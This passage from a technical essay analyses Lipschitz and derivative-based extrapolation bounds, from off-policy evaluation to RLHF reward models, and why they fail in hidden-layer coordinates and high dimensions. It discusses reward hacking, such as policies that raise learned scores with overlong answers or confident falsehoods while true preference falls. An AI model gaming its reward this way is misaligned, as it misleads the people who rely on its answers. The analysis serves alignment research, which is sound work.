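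The extra 25% are points outside the support where the function is still predictable, and such points are common in this design. In two dimensions, 43% of the outside region has a first input within the observed intervals and counts as outside only because of the irrelevant second input. In eight dimensions, the share is 72%. The score's advantage would probably be smaller if every input mattered.

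### Held-out ranges of real data

Pfister and Bühlmann then used two real datasets, one to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area, and the other to predict the age of an abalone, a kind of shellfish, from its sex and seven measurements of size and weight. They sorted the trees by crown area and the abalones by length, cut each dataset into eight groups of about equal size, and predicted each group from the other seven. For comparison, they repeated this with eight random groups.

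The aim was a prediction interval that contains 80% of new observations. Two of the standard methods estimate the 10th and 90th percentiles directly, one with a forest and the other with a neural network. The other two are conformal versions of these, which adjust the interval until it contains the right share of a calibration sample. Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage only for new data from the same distribution, so the guarantee does not extend to a range missing from the training data.

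All the methods did well on random groups. On some of the sorted groups, the standard intervals contained fewer than 80% of the observations, and conformal calibration did not fix this. Intervals built from the extrapolation bounds on the same percentile curves avoided this problem, but they tended to contain somewhat more than 80%, so they were wider than necessary. The two kinds of interval had similar coverage where the extrapolation score was low and differed where it was high.

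Pfister and Bühlmann read this as evidence that the assumption holds on both datasets. It is some evidence, but coverage is a lenient test, because a wide interval can contain 80% of the observations even when one of the percentile curves is outside its bounds. Also, six of the eight groups in each dataset have training data on both sides, which narrows the bounds. Only the smallest and largest groups, four in all, test what happens past the edge of the data, as with the 2,000-token answer in the length example.

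### Bounding the value of an untried policy

A similar problem arises when a company has records of decisions made one way and wants to know how another way would have performed. A policy here is any rule for choosing an action, such as which news article to show a visitor. Off-policy evaluation estimates the average outcome of a target policy from records made under a different logging policy. The usual methods either reweight the recorded outcomes or use a model to fill in the missing ones. If the target policy takes actions that the logging policy never took, the weights become infinite and the model has to extrapolate.

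Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, bound the target policy's value. They assume that each action's average outcome changes with the case's characteristics, or covariates, at a rate of at most L, a Lipschitz bound. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a 2026 survey, argues that such an interval is the correct answer when data are missing, not a sign of a weak method.

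Consider a single action. Let O be the cases in which the logging policy had some chance of taking it, and N the cases in which it had none. The records give an ordinary estimate of the contribution from O. For N, Khan and colleagues treat the average outcomes tᵢ as unknowns and solve a pair of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. The program for the lower limit is

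$$\min_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i\in N}\pi_e(X_i)\,t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad |t_i-t_j|\le L\,d(X_i,X_j),\qquad t_j=\hat\mu(X_j)\ \text{ for } j\in O.$$

Here Xᵢ is the list of covariates for case i, d is distance, π_e(Xᵢ) is the target policy's probability of taking the action, and μ̂ is a model fitted to the recorded outcomes. The program for the upper limit maximises the same sum.

With n cases there are about n² constraints, and a general-purpose solver could need on the order of n⁵ steps. Khan and colleagues prove that there is a much shorter way. The solution for each case in N is

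$$t_i=\max_{j\in O}\big[\hat\mu(X_j)-L\,d(X_i,X_j)\big],$$

which takes only about n² steps for all cases together. Constraints between two unobserved cases never matter, because by the triangle inequality a limit that reaches a case by way of another unobserved case is never tighter than the direct one. The formula is McShane's lower extension, which the program then averages over the cases where the target policy would act. If outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, any lower limit below 0 becomes 0. Using that range alone, with no limit on slope, gives the Manski bounds, the usual standard of comparison.

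Khan and colleagues also prove a rate of convergence, which Pfister and Bühlmann do not have for their bounds. The mean squared error of the estimated limit shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), where d is now the number of covariates, and in the worst case no method can do much better. With eight covariates, halving this error takes about 32 times as many records.

### Coverage and width in two examples

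Both examples are semi-synthetic, with real data and simulated policies. The first uses 1,299 yeast proteins, each with eight covariates between 0 and 1 and one of four class labels. An action is a guess at the label, and the reward is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The target policy picks labels according to the probabilities from a logistic regression. The logging policy does the same, except that it never picks a label with probability below 5%. Khan and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of each size and counted how often the interval, with a tolerance of 0.01 at each end, contained the true value.

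| Assumed L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No slope limit | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Coverage collapses for L = 1 and L = 2 because, with enough records, the fitted model is steeper than L among the logged cases, so the linear programs have no solution. Data can therefore show when L is too low for the region they cover.

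The bottom row assumes only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, which is true here, yet its coverage is just 75% with 1,000 records. Much of the shortfall in small samples must therefore come from noise in the part that the records identify. Khan and colleagues consider values of L = 3 and above plausible because they do nearly as well as no limit at all. But L = 5 is a weak assumption, because it allows the expected outcomes of two proteins that differ by only 0.2 in one covariate to differ by the full range from 0 to 1.

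A separate comparison measured the width of the intervals, with L = 1 and each covariate reduced to above or below 0.5. The intervals had an average width of 0.0031 with 1,000 records and 0.0017 with 3,000. Those from an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues were 40–60% wider. This comparison provides little evidence about the value of a slope limit, because two different cases with yes-or-no covariates are at least 1 apart in Euclidean distance. With L = 1, a case unlike those on record can therefore have any outcome from 0 to 1.

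The second example uses an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. Yahoo had picked the featured article at random, so the full records show how often visitors would have clicked under other policies. Khan and colleagues discarded records to imitate a more selective logging policy, under which visitors who scored 0.5 or less on one characteristic saw only the more promising half of the articles. They then evaluated policies with thresholds below 0.5, which would show the other half to some visitors who never saw those articles in the reduced log.

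| New threshold | Share of points without overlap | Reduction in width from Manski bounds, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |

The slope limit helps less at lower thresholds because the unseen cases lie further from the recorded ones. The fitted model on its own overestimated the click rate. For the larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the full random records, which is a weaker result than containing the true rate.

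### How steep to assume the function is

Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision rather than committing to one value of L in advance. For example, if Yahoo would adopt the 0.3 threshold only with a click rate of at least 4.5%, the bounds guarantee that rate if L is at most 0.5, and the company can ask whether so small an L is believable. The steepest slope of the fitted model among the recorded cases gives only a minimum for L, because the outcome may be much steeper where there are no records, a possibility that Pfister and Bühlmann rule out by assumption.

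Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, object that the method of Khan and colleagues depends heavily on the fitted model, so its guarantees can weaken when the fit is imperfect. Their intervals account directly for finite-sample noise. They set the slope bound L to a high percentile of the slopes measured where data are plentiful, because noise can inflate the maximum. In their simulation, the 80th percentile gave an L of about 5 and the 95th gave about 14. Coverage was reliable at 14, and they warn that lower values may understate the uncertainty.

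They also used data on 539 people and 60 covariates from a randomised trial of cash bonuses for finding work, and simulated studies in which some kinds of people very rarely received the treatment. As such people became more common, the coverage of a standard method that drops them got much worse, while the slope-based intervals kept better coverage.

Setting L too low did less harm in the simulations of *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*. Intervals meant to cover the truth 95% of the time covered it 97% of the time with L at half its correct value, and 93% with L at a quarter. The bounds guard against a worst case that rarely occurs, so they are usually wider than they need to be, but how much wider depends on the function. The paper also notes that Khan and colleagues provide no confidence intervals for their bounds, and that Pfister and Bühlmann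 do not solve the problem that taking a maximum or minimum over anchors causes for standard confidence intervals.

The same paper applies slope limits to data on pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. Farms there tend to use several pesticides together, so the data contain few women with low exposure to one pesticide class and high exposure to the rest. The bounds and a standard analysis that ignores this gap led to different conclusions about whether reducing exposure to a single class would change the risk of high blood pressure.

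These independent tests use a single Lipschitz constant, so they don't test limits that differ by direction. They also assume that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) drops this assumption and notes that hidden factors can leave an effect undetermined even where data are plentiful.

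*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) derives intervals without a slope limit. Their width is proportional to the share of people for whom one of the treatments never occurs, so they are informative when that share is small but very wide when most cases lie outside the data.

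## Applying the bounds to human preference data

Preference data record only which of two answers somebody picked, whereas click rates and tree measurements record the outcome of interest directly. The answers are also texts rather than numbers. No published work appears to have applied Pfister and Bühlmann's framework to reward models, so any derivation below without a named source is original.

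Bounds are useful for true preference, which is unknown outside the support of the preference data. They would be of little use for the learned score, because anyone who has the network can compute it for any output. The natural approach is to treat the learned score as an estimate of true preference where people compared answers, estimate its slopes there, and use them to bound true preference elsewhere. The derivative-extrapolating assumption is then a claim about human judgement, so making the reward model smoother does not make the assumption true.

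### Maximising the lower bound

Suppose that true preference f satisfies the assumption and that the learned score is accurate on the support. For any policy π, write f(π) for the average true preference of its answers and B^lo(π) for the average of their lower bounds. Let π_lo be the policy with the highest average lower bound, and let π₀ be any policy whose answers all stay inside the support. Then

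$$f(\pi_{\text{lo}}) \;\ge\; B^{\text{lo}}(\pi_{\text{lo}}) \;\ge\; B^{\text{lo}}(\pi_0) \;=\; f(\pi_0).$$

The first inequality holds because true preference is never below its lower bound, and the second because π_lo maximises that bound. The equality holds because the upper and lower bounds are equal on the support. A policy trained this way is therefore at least as good as the best policy that stays within the data, and its average true preference is at least its average lower bound.

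In the length example, the lower bound follows the true curve up to 1,000 tokens and then falls by 0.1 points per hundred tokens. Its maximum is 3.1, at 800 tokens, so the policy writes 800-token answers and people value them at 3.1.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) proved a guarantee of this kind for decision rules. The existing rule assigns each case an action by a fixed formula, so the records never show what another action would have done. The method bounds these missing outcomes, for example with a Lipschitz limit, and picks the rule with the best worst case. The chosen rule is never worse than the existing one if the true outcomes obey the limit and the existing rule is among the candidates. In a numerical example with the correct Lipschitz constants, the chosen rule improved outcomes by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible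 rule.

The difference is the loss from caution, and Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the width of the bounds limits it. In the length example, true preference at 2,000 tokens could be as high as 7. If it were, a policy that stopped at 800 tokens would lose 3.9 points. A cautious method can also leave the existing policy unchanged. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied theirs to 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring system helps judges decide whom to release before trial. When they gave heavy weight to avoiding a new violent offence, the method kept the existing rule for flagging that risk. It also kept the existing bail recommendations, because the data were too noisy to justify a change.

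*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) describes a harsher alternative, which gives every unsupported action the lowest possible reward. The rewards in that paper have a minimum, but Bradley-Terry scores do not, so for a language model this would amount to a ban on leaving the support. A slope limit allows some departures, for example in directions that made no difference within the data.

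### Clipping the learned score

A less drastic option is to keep the learned score r and move it to the nearest bound whenever it falls outside the interval:

$$r_{\text{clip}}(y) = \min\big\{\max\{r(y),\, B^{\text{lo}}(y)\},\, B^{\text{up}}(y)\big\}.$$

If true preference lies in the interval, clipping cannot increase the absolute error for any output. Suppose the learned score at 2,000 tokens is 12 and true preference is 4. Clipping lowers the score to the upper bound of 7, which reduces the error from 8 to 3. The error falls by the full 5 points that the score moves because true preference is below the upper bound.

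Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, prove a similar result for whole functions. They draw a ball of radius δ around a function known to lie within δ of the true one. If an approximation lies a distance Δ outside the ball, moving it to the nearest point of the ball reduces its error by at least Δ√(Δ/(δ+Δ)) and at most Δ. The result requires the ball to contain the true function, and Hay and Sharon warn that too small a radius may exclude it.

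Reducing the error in every output's score does not guarantee a better ranking. Suppose people value a 1,250-token answer and a 2,500-token answer equally, at 3 points, and the reward model gives both a score of 8. Both scores are 5 points too high, which does not affect the ranking. If the upper bounds are 4 for the shorter answer and 9 for the longer one, clipping reduces the shorter answer's score to 4 and leaves the longer one's at 8. The longer answer now scores 4 points higher, so training would push the policy towards it.

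Clipping improves one worst-case guarantee. The true preference lost by picking the highest-scoring output is at most twice the largest error over all outputs, and clipping cannot increase that error. But a policy can still raise its score by following the upper bound, which rises by 0.4 points per hundred tokens.

### What comparisons reveal about slopes

People normally compare two answers to the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding a constant that depends on the prompt to both scores leaves the comparison probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine f(x, y), the true preference for answer y to prompt x. They can determine only its value relative to a reference answer y₀,

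$$g(x,y) = f(x,y) - f(x,y_0),$$

and the bounds have to apply to g.

This is enough for choosing a policy, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answer is best. Some training algorithms remove the constant. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the algorithm subtracts their average score from each answer's score.

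A slope limit also constrains the difference between two scores more tightly than the scores themselves. At 2,000 tokens, true preference lies between 2 and 7, and at 2,100 tokens between 1.9 and 7.4. These intervals alone hardly constrain which answer is better, but the slope limit also applies between the two lengths, so the longer answer can be at most 0.1 points worse or 0.4 points better. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) uses a related limit on how fast the difference between two groups' outcomes can change.

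The bounds are hard to apply because each prompt has few anchors, the compared answers from which the bounds extend. Anchors must come from the same prompt as the answer being scored, because each prompt's scores include an unknown constant. If the constants for two prompts differ by 5 points, using an anchor from one to limit a score in the other makes the limit wrong by 5 points. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that each answer typically appears in a single comparison, which gives N/2 comparisons for N answers. Estimating N separate scores would take on the order of N log N comparisons.

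With so few anchors, we have to pool slopes across prompts and also assume that their range is the same for every prompt. This is doubtful even for length, since an extra hundred tokens may improve an essay but spoil the answer to a yes-or-no question. A range that covers both cases is wide, and a range estimated mostly from essays is wrong for yes-or-no questions.

Comparing answers to different prompts would relate the constants to one another, and Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt. The comparisons still have to connect the relevant kinds of text. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

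Choices may also depend on something other than preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j as

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where v is the value a careful judge would assign, β is the attention paid to the pair, and η is a default tendency, such as picking the first answer shown. For any values and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. More comparisons of the same kind therefore cannot separate the three. Suppose people only skim long answers, so that β is 0.5 and there is no default tendency. A careful judge's preference that falls by 0.2 points per hundred tokens would then appear to fall by 0.1, and the lower bound would be too high.

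### Near-unanimous choices

The Bradley-Terry model converts a probability p into a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 points to this difference, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.7 points. If all the judges of a pair agree, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so the difference the network learns depends on how long it trains and how strongly training penalises large weights.

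Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how far a small discrepancy can spread. In their example, people prefer answer A to answer C 99% of the time and answer C to answer B 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the second figure exactly but miss the first by about one percentage point, learning 99.99% and 98.01%. Their predictions for A against B are then 99.5% and 50%. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the higher figure, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

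Extrapolation bounds are especially vulnerable to this because they depend on the most extreme slope in the data. The two learned probabilities for A against C correspond to score differences of 9.2 and 3.9. If A were 100 tokens longer than C, these differences would be the slopes per hundred tokens, and the upper bound at 2,000 tokens in the length example would be 95 or 42, respectively. A single lopsided pair could determine the bound for every long answer. Using a high percentile of the slopes instead of the maximum, as Ma and colleagues do, would reduce this sensitivity but exclude some genuinely steep slopes.

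### Choosing coordinates for text

A text is a sequence of tokens, and each token is a categorical variable, so there is no slope between one word and another. The framework cannot extrapolate to new categories, and almost every new answer is a new sequence. The bounds therefore cannot be applied to text until it is converted into numbers.

Those numbers, the coordinates, must meet two conditions. Texts with the same coordinates must have the same true preference, or at least a stable average, and the slope limits must hold between texts. The line between two texts' coordinates may pass through points that match no text, where true preference is undefined, so the slope limits can't be stated with derivatives there. They can instead be stated with the difference in preference between two texts divided by the distance between their coordinates. By McShane's theorem, a function with a Lipschitz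 limit between texts extends to all the points in between.

The choice of coordinates can affect the bounds more than the data does. If we use the logarithm of length as the coordinate for the same length curve, the slope on the support runs from −1 to 0.8. The table compares the resulting bounds with the original ones.

| Answer length | Bounds using length | Bounds using log length |
|---|---|---|
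| 2,000 tokens | 2 to 7 | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| 10,000 tokens | −6 to 39 | 0.7 to 4.8 |

Both columns use the same curve and data. The log version assumes that doubling an answer's length has a limited effect, while the original assumes that adding a hundred tokens has a limited effect. We cannot determine from comparisons of answers below 1,000 tokens which assumption is right at 10,000 tokens.

A neural network's coordinates can also place two answers close together when people value them very differently. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in medical advice adds one character but could turn a good answer into a dangerous one. If the network places the two answers 0.1 units apart and people value them 5 points apart, the slope is 50 points per unit. The bounds in that direction will be very wide if the dataset includes such a pair, and narrower but possibly false if it doesn't.

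### Why the last hidden layer gives no warning

The most obvious coordinates are the numbers in the reward model's last hidden layer, h, which its final linear layer turns into a score:

$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. In any direction v, the slope of r is w·v, the same at every point. The smallest and largest slopes are therefore equal, and substituting them into the first-order upper bound gives

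$$B^{\text{up}}(h) = \inf_{h_0\in\mathcal{D}}\big[w\cdot h_0 + b + w\cdot(h-h_0)\big] = w\cdot h + b = r.$$

The anchor h₀ cancels, and the lower bound gives the same result, so the two bounds are equal for every output. The extrapolation score is therefore zero everywhere, including for gibberish. Clipping has no effect, and maximising the lower bound is the same as maximising the learned score.

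The bounds coincide because the reward model is linear in h, whether or not true preference is linear too. A straight line fitted to the length curve for answers spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 tokens is about 1.92 + 0.15x. At 2,000 tokens, its prediction and both bounds are 4.9, whereas the true curve's slopes allow anything from 2 to 7. In an illustration by Pfister and Bühlmann, linear regression fits two datasets almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but extrapolates well on only one of them.

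For a reward model, a good linear fit is particularly weak evidence. Training adjusts h as well as w, so it can change h until a linear function fits the comparisons. Nothing in training makes true preference linear in h for answers that nobody compared.

When true preference is linear in the coordinates, coinciding bounds are correct. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with a linear true reward and 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers. The training data contained 10,000 comparisons, all among the first 50 responses. Training on them still raised the probability of the best of the 100 responses, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell.

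Running Xtrapolation on the reward model's scores would not solve the problem, because Xtrapolation uses only the model's predictions, which are exactly linear in h. One would have to either fit a more flexible function of h to the original comparisons or compute slopes with respect to coordinates from an earlier layer, in which the learned score is not linear.

### Directions along which the data never vary

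Even if true preference is linear in h, the comparisons may not determine all of w. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on w only through w·(h_a − h_b), where h_a and h_b belong to the two answers in a pair. Let V be the space spanned by these differences, and let u be a direction perpendicular to V. Adding any multiple of u to w leaves every w·(h_a − h_b) unchanged, so the loss is the same whether the slope along u is 0, 5 or −500.

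With h held fixed, gradient descent updates w only by combinations of the observed differences, which lie in V. The part of w outside V therefore keeps its random starting value unless the training includes a penalty that shrinks it. If developers train the whole network, h also changes and this argument is only approximate.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) analyses best-of-n sampling under this kind of error. In its simplified model, the learned score and true preference agree within V, true preference does not depend on anything outside V, and the features are normally distributed. Let ρ be the standard deviation of the part of the learned score that comes from outside V, divided by the standard deviation of true preference. Picking the answer with the highest learned score then achieves 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the best available gain in true preference, which is 71% for ρ =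 1 and 32% for ρ = 3. The gain still grows with n, so the model accounts for wasted optimisation but not for an eventual fall in true quality.

The extrapolation bounds don't help when the data don't determine the slope. Pfister and Bühlmann treat the bounds as determined by the distribution of the data, but this requires data that vary in every direction. Suppose every compared answer has one heading per 200 tokens. We can then estimate the effect of adding 200 tokens and a heading together, but not the effect of adding a heading alone. The derivative-extrapolating assumption uses the range of slopes observed in each direction, and these data contain no observed slopes for adding headings alone.

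Software may hide this gap, because many least-squares routines report a slope of zero for an input that never varies, the smallest value consistent with the data. Headings then have no effect on the bounds, and an answer with 500 headings gets an extrapolation score of zero. In practice, an input rarely stays exactly constant, but small variation is nearly as bad. If compared answers differ by at most 0.01 units along some direction, an error of 10 in the slope changes their score differences by at most 0.1 points, but it changes a policy's score error by 10 points when the policy moves one unit along that direction.

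Other methods address this uncertainty directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes an approach that considers every list of weights reasonably consistent with the comparisons and uses the one that gives the policy the lowest reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a lower confidence limit for each candidate answer's score and picks the answer with the highest limit. The chosen answer's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Such limits are loose where the data barely vary, which is where the slope bounds give false certainty, but they assume that the linear form is correct.

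Ono and colleagues instead let w move by up to ε in any direction, which requires no access to the preference data. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. In the worst case, a positive advantage falls by ε times the distance between the answer's h and the group's average h. A Lipschitz bound of ε on the *error* would give the same correction, because under the linear model the error's slope is the difference between the learned and true weights. Limiting the slope of the error is more relevant than limiting the slope of the score, but ε can't be estimated from preference data along directions in which the data never vary.

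### Thousands of dimensions

The last hidden layer of a language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically contains about 4,000 numbers. If 4,096 coordinates varied independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two random points would be about 90.5 units apart, give or take 1. Among 100,000 compared answers, the nearest to a new one would be about 86 units away and the farthest about 95. Even an ordinary new answer would therefore be nearly as far from its nearest neighbour as from everything else, and the upper and lower bounds would stay far apart even within the support. Real coordinates are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller, but even with 50 independent dimensions, distances would vary by only about 10%.

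Learning the function becomes very slow. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the error of a Bradley-Terry network's predicted probabilities, which shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of coordinates, and s measures how smooth and regular the true probabilities are. With s = 2, halving this limit takes 64 times as many comparisons in 10 dimensions and about 67 million times as many in 50. In 4,096 dimensions, the factor has more than 600 digits. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and a network can do far better if preference depends on only a few directions. But the theorem is about probabilities, and slopes are harder to estimate than values.

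Taking the largest and smallest estimated slopes makes the noise worse. Suppose the true slope in some direction is constant, and each of 100,000 estimates has a random error of 0.01. The largest estimate will typically be about 0.044 too high and the smallest 0.044 too low. Over a distance of 86 units, those errors alone make the interval from a single anchor 7.6 points wide. Searching over many anchors would narrow the interval, but partly by selecting anchors whose errors happen to tighten the bounds.

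Computation is a further obstacle. For 100,000 answers, Xtrapolation would need 4,096 forests and some 410 million slopes, and each new answer would require ten billion anchor-gradient pairs. Using only nearby anchors reduces this number, but it relies on some anchors being much nearer than others.

An alternative is to use a few coordinates that people can name, such as length, number of headings and reading difficulty. A developer can then estimate slopes and check whether the data vary in each direction. But true preference depends on much else. The bounds would apply only to the average preference for answers with given values of these coordinates, and that average depends on who writes the answers. A policy could exploit whatever the coordinates omit, for example by keeping all three at ordinary values while filling its answers with confident falsehoods. The average preference in the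 data for answers with those values would then not predict how people would judge the policy's answers.

### When preference reverses

All the guarantees also depend on the derivative-extrapolating assumption, which fails if people's preferences change more sharply outside the data than inside it. In the length example, the steepest fall in the data is 0.1 points per hundred tokens. Suppose people lose patience at 1,000 tokens, and true preference then falls by 0.5 points per hundred. At 2,000 tokens, true preference is 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2, which is below the lower bound of 2. Clipping would then do harm by raising a correct learned score of −2 to 2.

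If the data had contained even a short stretch with a slope of −0.5, the lower bound at 2,000 tokens would have been −2, and it would have held. But the slope estimate would have to capture that stretch, and Xtrapolation's smoothing could easily flatten a short, steep fall.

A policy that maximises the lower bound avoids the reversal in this example because the bound already falls past 800 tokens, so the policy gains nothing by writing more. But maximising the lower bound is cautious only in directions where the data include a decline. Suppose people had judged only answers of up to 600 tokens. Over that range, the slope of the curve is between 0.1 and 0.4, so the lower bound keeps rising with length, from 3 at 600 tokens to 4.4 at 2,000. A policy allowed to write 2,000 tokens would do so, even though the true preference at that length is −2.

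Preference data may well lack such declines. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* notes that whoever collects data is likely to avoid actions with low rewards, to spare users. Developers similarly collect comparisons on answers from a reasonably good model, which seldom writes 5,000 words in reply to a simple question. The data's support then ends roughly where answers start to get bad, and the steepest declines lie just outside it.

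Evidence that human preferences reverse in this way is indirect. Gao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured declines in quality under continued optimisation, and Yu and colleagues found that the share of correct answers to mathematics problems eventually fell as best-of-n sampling chose from more candidates. These results show that quality declines as optimisation continues, but not how people's judgement changes along a fixed coordinate, or whether it falls faster outside the data than within them. In the mathematics experiment, the standard of correctness never changed, and selection favoured worse answers.

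A direct test would be to have people compare answers that vary along one coordinate, such as length, far past the range of an existing dataset, and check whether the new slopes stay within the old range. Including some deliberately overlong answers would also improve the bounds, because the data would then show how steeply preference falls with excess length, and the lower bound would allow equally steep falls everywhere. This is easy to do for length but harder for the thousands of coordinates in a hidden layer, because a developer would first have to work out which directions a policy is likely to exploit, and then write answers that vary along them.

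## What theorems say about optimising a slope-bounded reward

A developer can limit the slope of the learned score, for instance by penalising steepness during training. Several theorems then limit how much the score can rise as a policy moves away from the reference model. Limiting how far true human preference can fall is harder, because that also depends on how sharply human judgement changes outside the data, which the developer cannot control.

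### How error grows with distance

Write r for the learned score, f for true preference and e = r − f for the error. Suppose that r has Lipschitz bound L_r, that f has Lipschitz bound L_f, and that an output y lies at distance d from y₀, the nearest answer that people compared. Between y₀ and y, the learned score changes by at most L_r·d and true preference by at most L_f·d, so

$$|e(y)| \le |e(y_0)| + (L_r + L_f)\,d.$$

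In the earlier case where people lose patience at 1,000 tokens, true preference then falls by 0.5 points per hundred tokens, from 3 at 1,000 tokens to −2 at 2,000. If the learned score is also 3 at 1,000 tokens but keeps rising by 0.4 points per hundred, it reaches 7 at 2,000. The gap is then (0.4 + 0.5) × 10 = 9, the largest that the inequality allows.

Limiting the learned score controls only one of the two terms. If the developer forced the score to stay flat beyond 1,000 tokens, the gap at 2,000 tokens would still be 5. A limit can also increase the error. If the reward model had correctly learned that answers get worse by 0.5 points per hundred tokens, the error would not grow with length. Capping the slope at 0.1 would then make it grow by 0.4 points per hundred tokens.

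If y and y₀ answer the same prompt, the unknown constant in that prompt's scores cancels in e(y) − e(y₀), which is also at most (L_r + L_f)·d.

The loss in true preference between y₀ and y is at most L_f·d, whatever the learned score. An answer of 2,000 tokens is 5 points worse in true preference than one of 1,000 tokens, however the reward model scores them. A limit on L_r can therefore help only by reducing the reward for the longer answer, so that the policy is less likely to produce it.

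### The limit on average score gain

A policy produces a distribution of outputs, so we need a distance between distributions. If we pair each of the policy's outputs with one of the reference model's, we can average the distance within pairs. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average that any pairing achieves. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (Raginsky and Sason, 2015) describes it as the least effort needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, when the effort of moving a grain equals the distance it travels.

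Within each pair, the scores differ by at most L_r times the distance. Averaging over the best pairing gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le L_r\, W(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If a policy adds 300 tokens to every answer, W is 3 (measured in hundreds of tokens), so the average score can rise by at most 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, no smaller limit holds for all functions with the same Lipschitz bound.

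Wasserstein distance and KL divergence can differ widely. The policy described earlier that prints one very improbable string 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.94 nats. If that string lies 50 units from a typical answer, W is about 0.5, and with L_r = 0.4 the average score can rise by at most about 0.2 points. If the string lies 50,000 units away, the average score can rise by up to about 200 points, but the KL divergence is still 0.94 nats. A policy that makes a small but very unusual change to every answer has a small W and a large KL divergence.

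This suggests penalising Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) proposes such a penalty, with a cost for replacing any token in the vocabulary with any other. It approximates the distance because the exact calculation requires a linear program too large to solve at every step. However, the penalty compares the two models' next-token distributions, so it does not directly limit the distance between whole answers, which the inequality above requires.

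### From distance to KL divergence

Developers usually measure KL divergence, and for some reference models it limits the Wasserstein distance. A *transport inequality* with constant σ holds for the reference model if every policy π satisfies

$$W(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The average score gain is then at most L_r·σ·√(2·KL). With L_r = 0.4, σ = 2 and a KL divergence of 8 nats, the bound is 0.4 × 2 × 4 = 3.2 points.

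Raginsky and Sason give the exact condition, a theorem by Bobkov and Götze. The inequality holds if and only if every function with Lipschitz bound 1 has *sub-Gaussian* values under the reference model, with the same σ. A random quantity Z is sub-Gaussian if, for every λ,

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda (Z-\mathbb{E}Z)}\big] \le \tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2,$$

which makes extreme values about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original proof uses the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, as *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) explains.

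The limit of 3.2 points can be reached. Suppose the reference model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 tokens (σ = 2, in hundreds of tokens), and the score rises by 0.4 per hundred tokens at every length. A policy that adds 800 tokens to each answer has a KL divergence of 8²/(2 × 2²) = 8 nats and gains 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points. Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, note that shifting a normal distribution always gives equality.

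The same inequality applies to true preference, with L_f in place of L_r. If each extra hundred tokens lowers true preference by 0.5 points, the 800 extra tokens lower its average by 4 points, the most that L_f = 0.5 allows at 8 nats. The policy gets steadily worse as its score improves, even though the slope limits hold, the lengths are very well behaved and the KL divergence is moderate.

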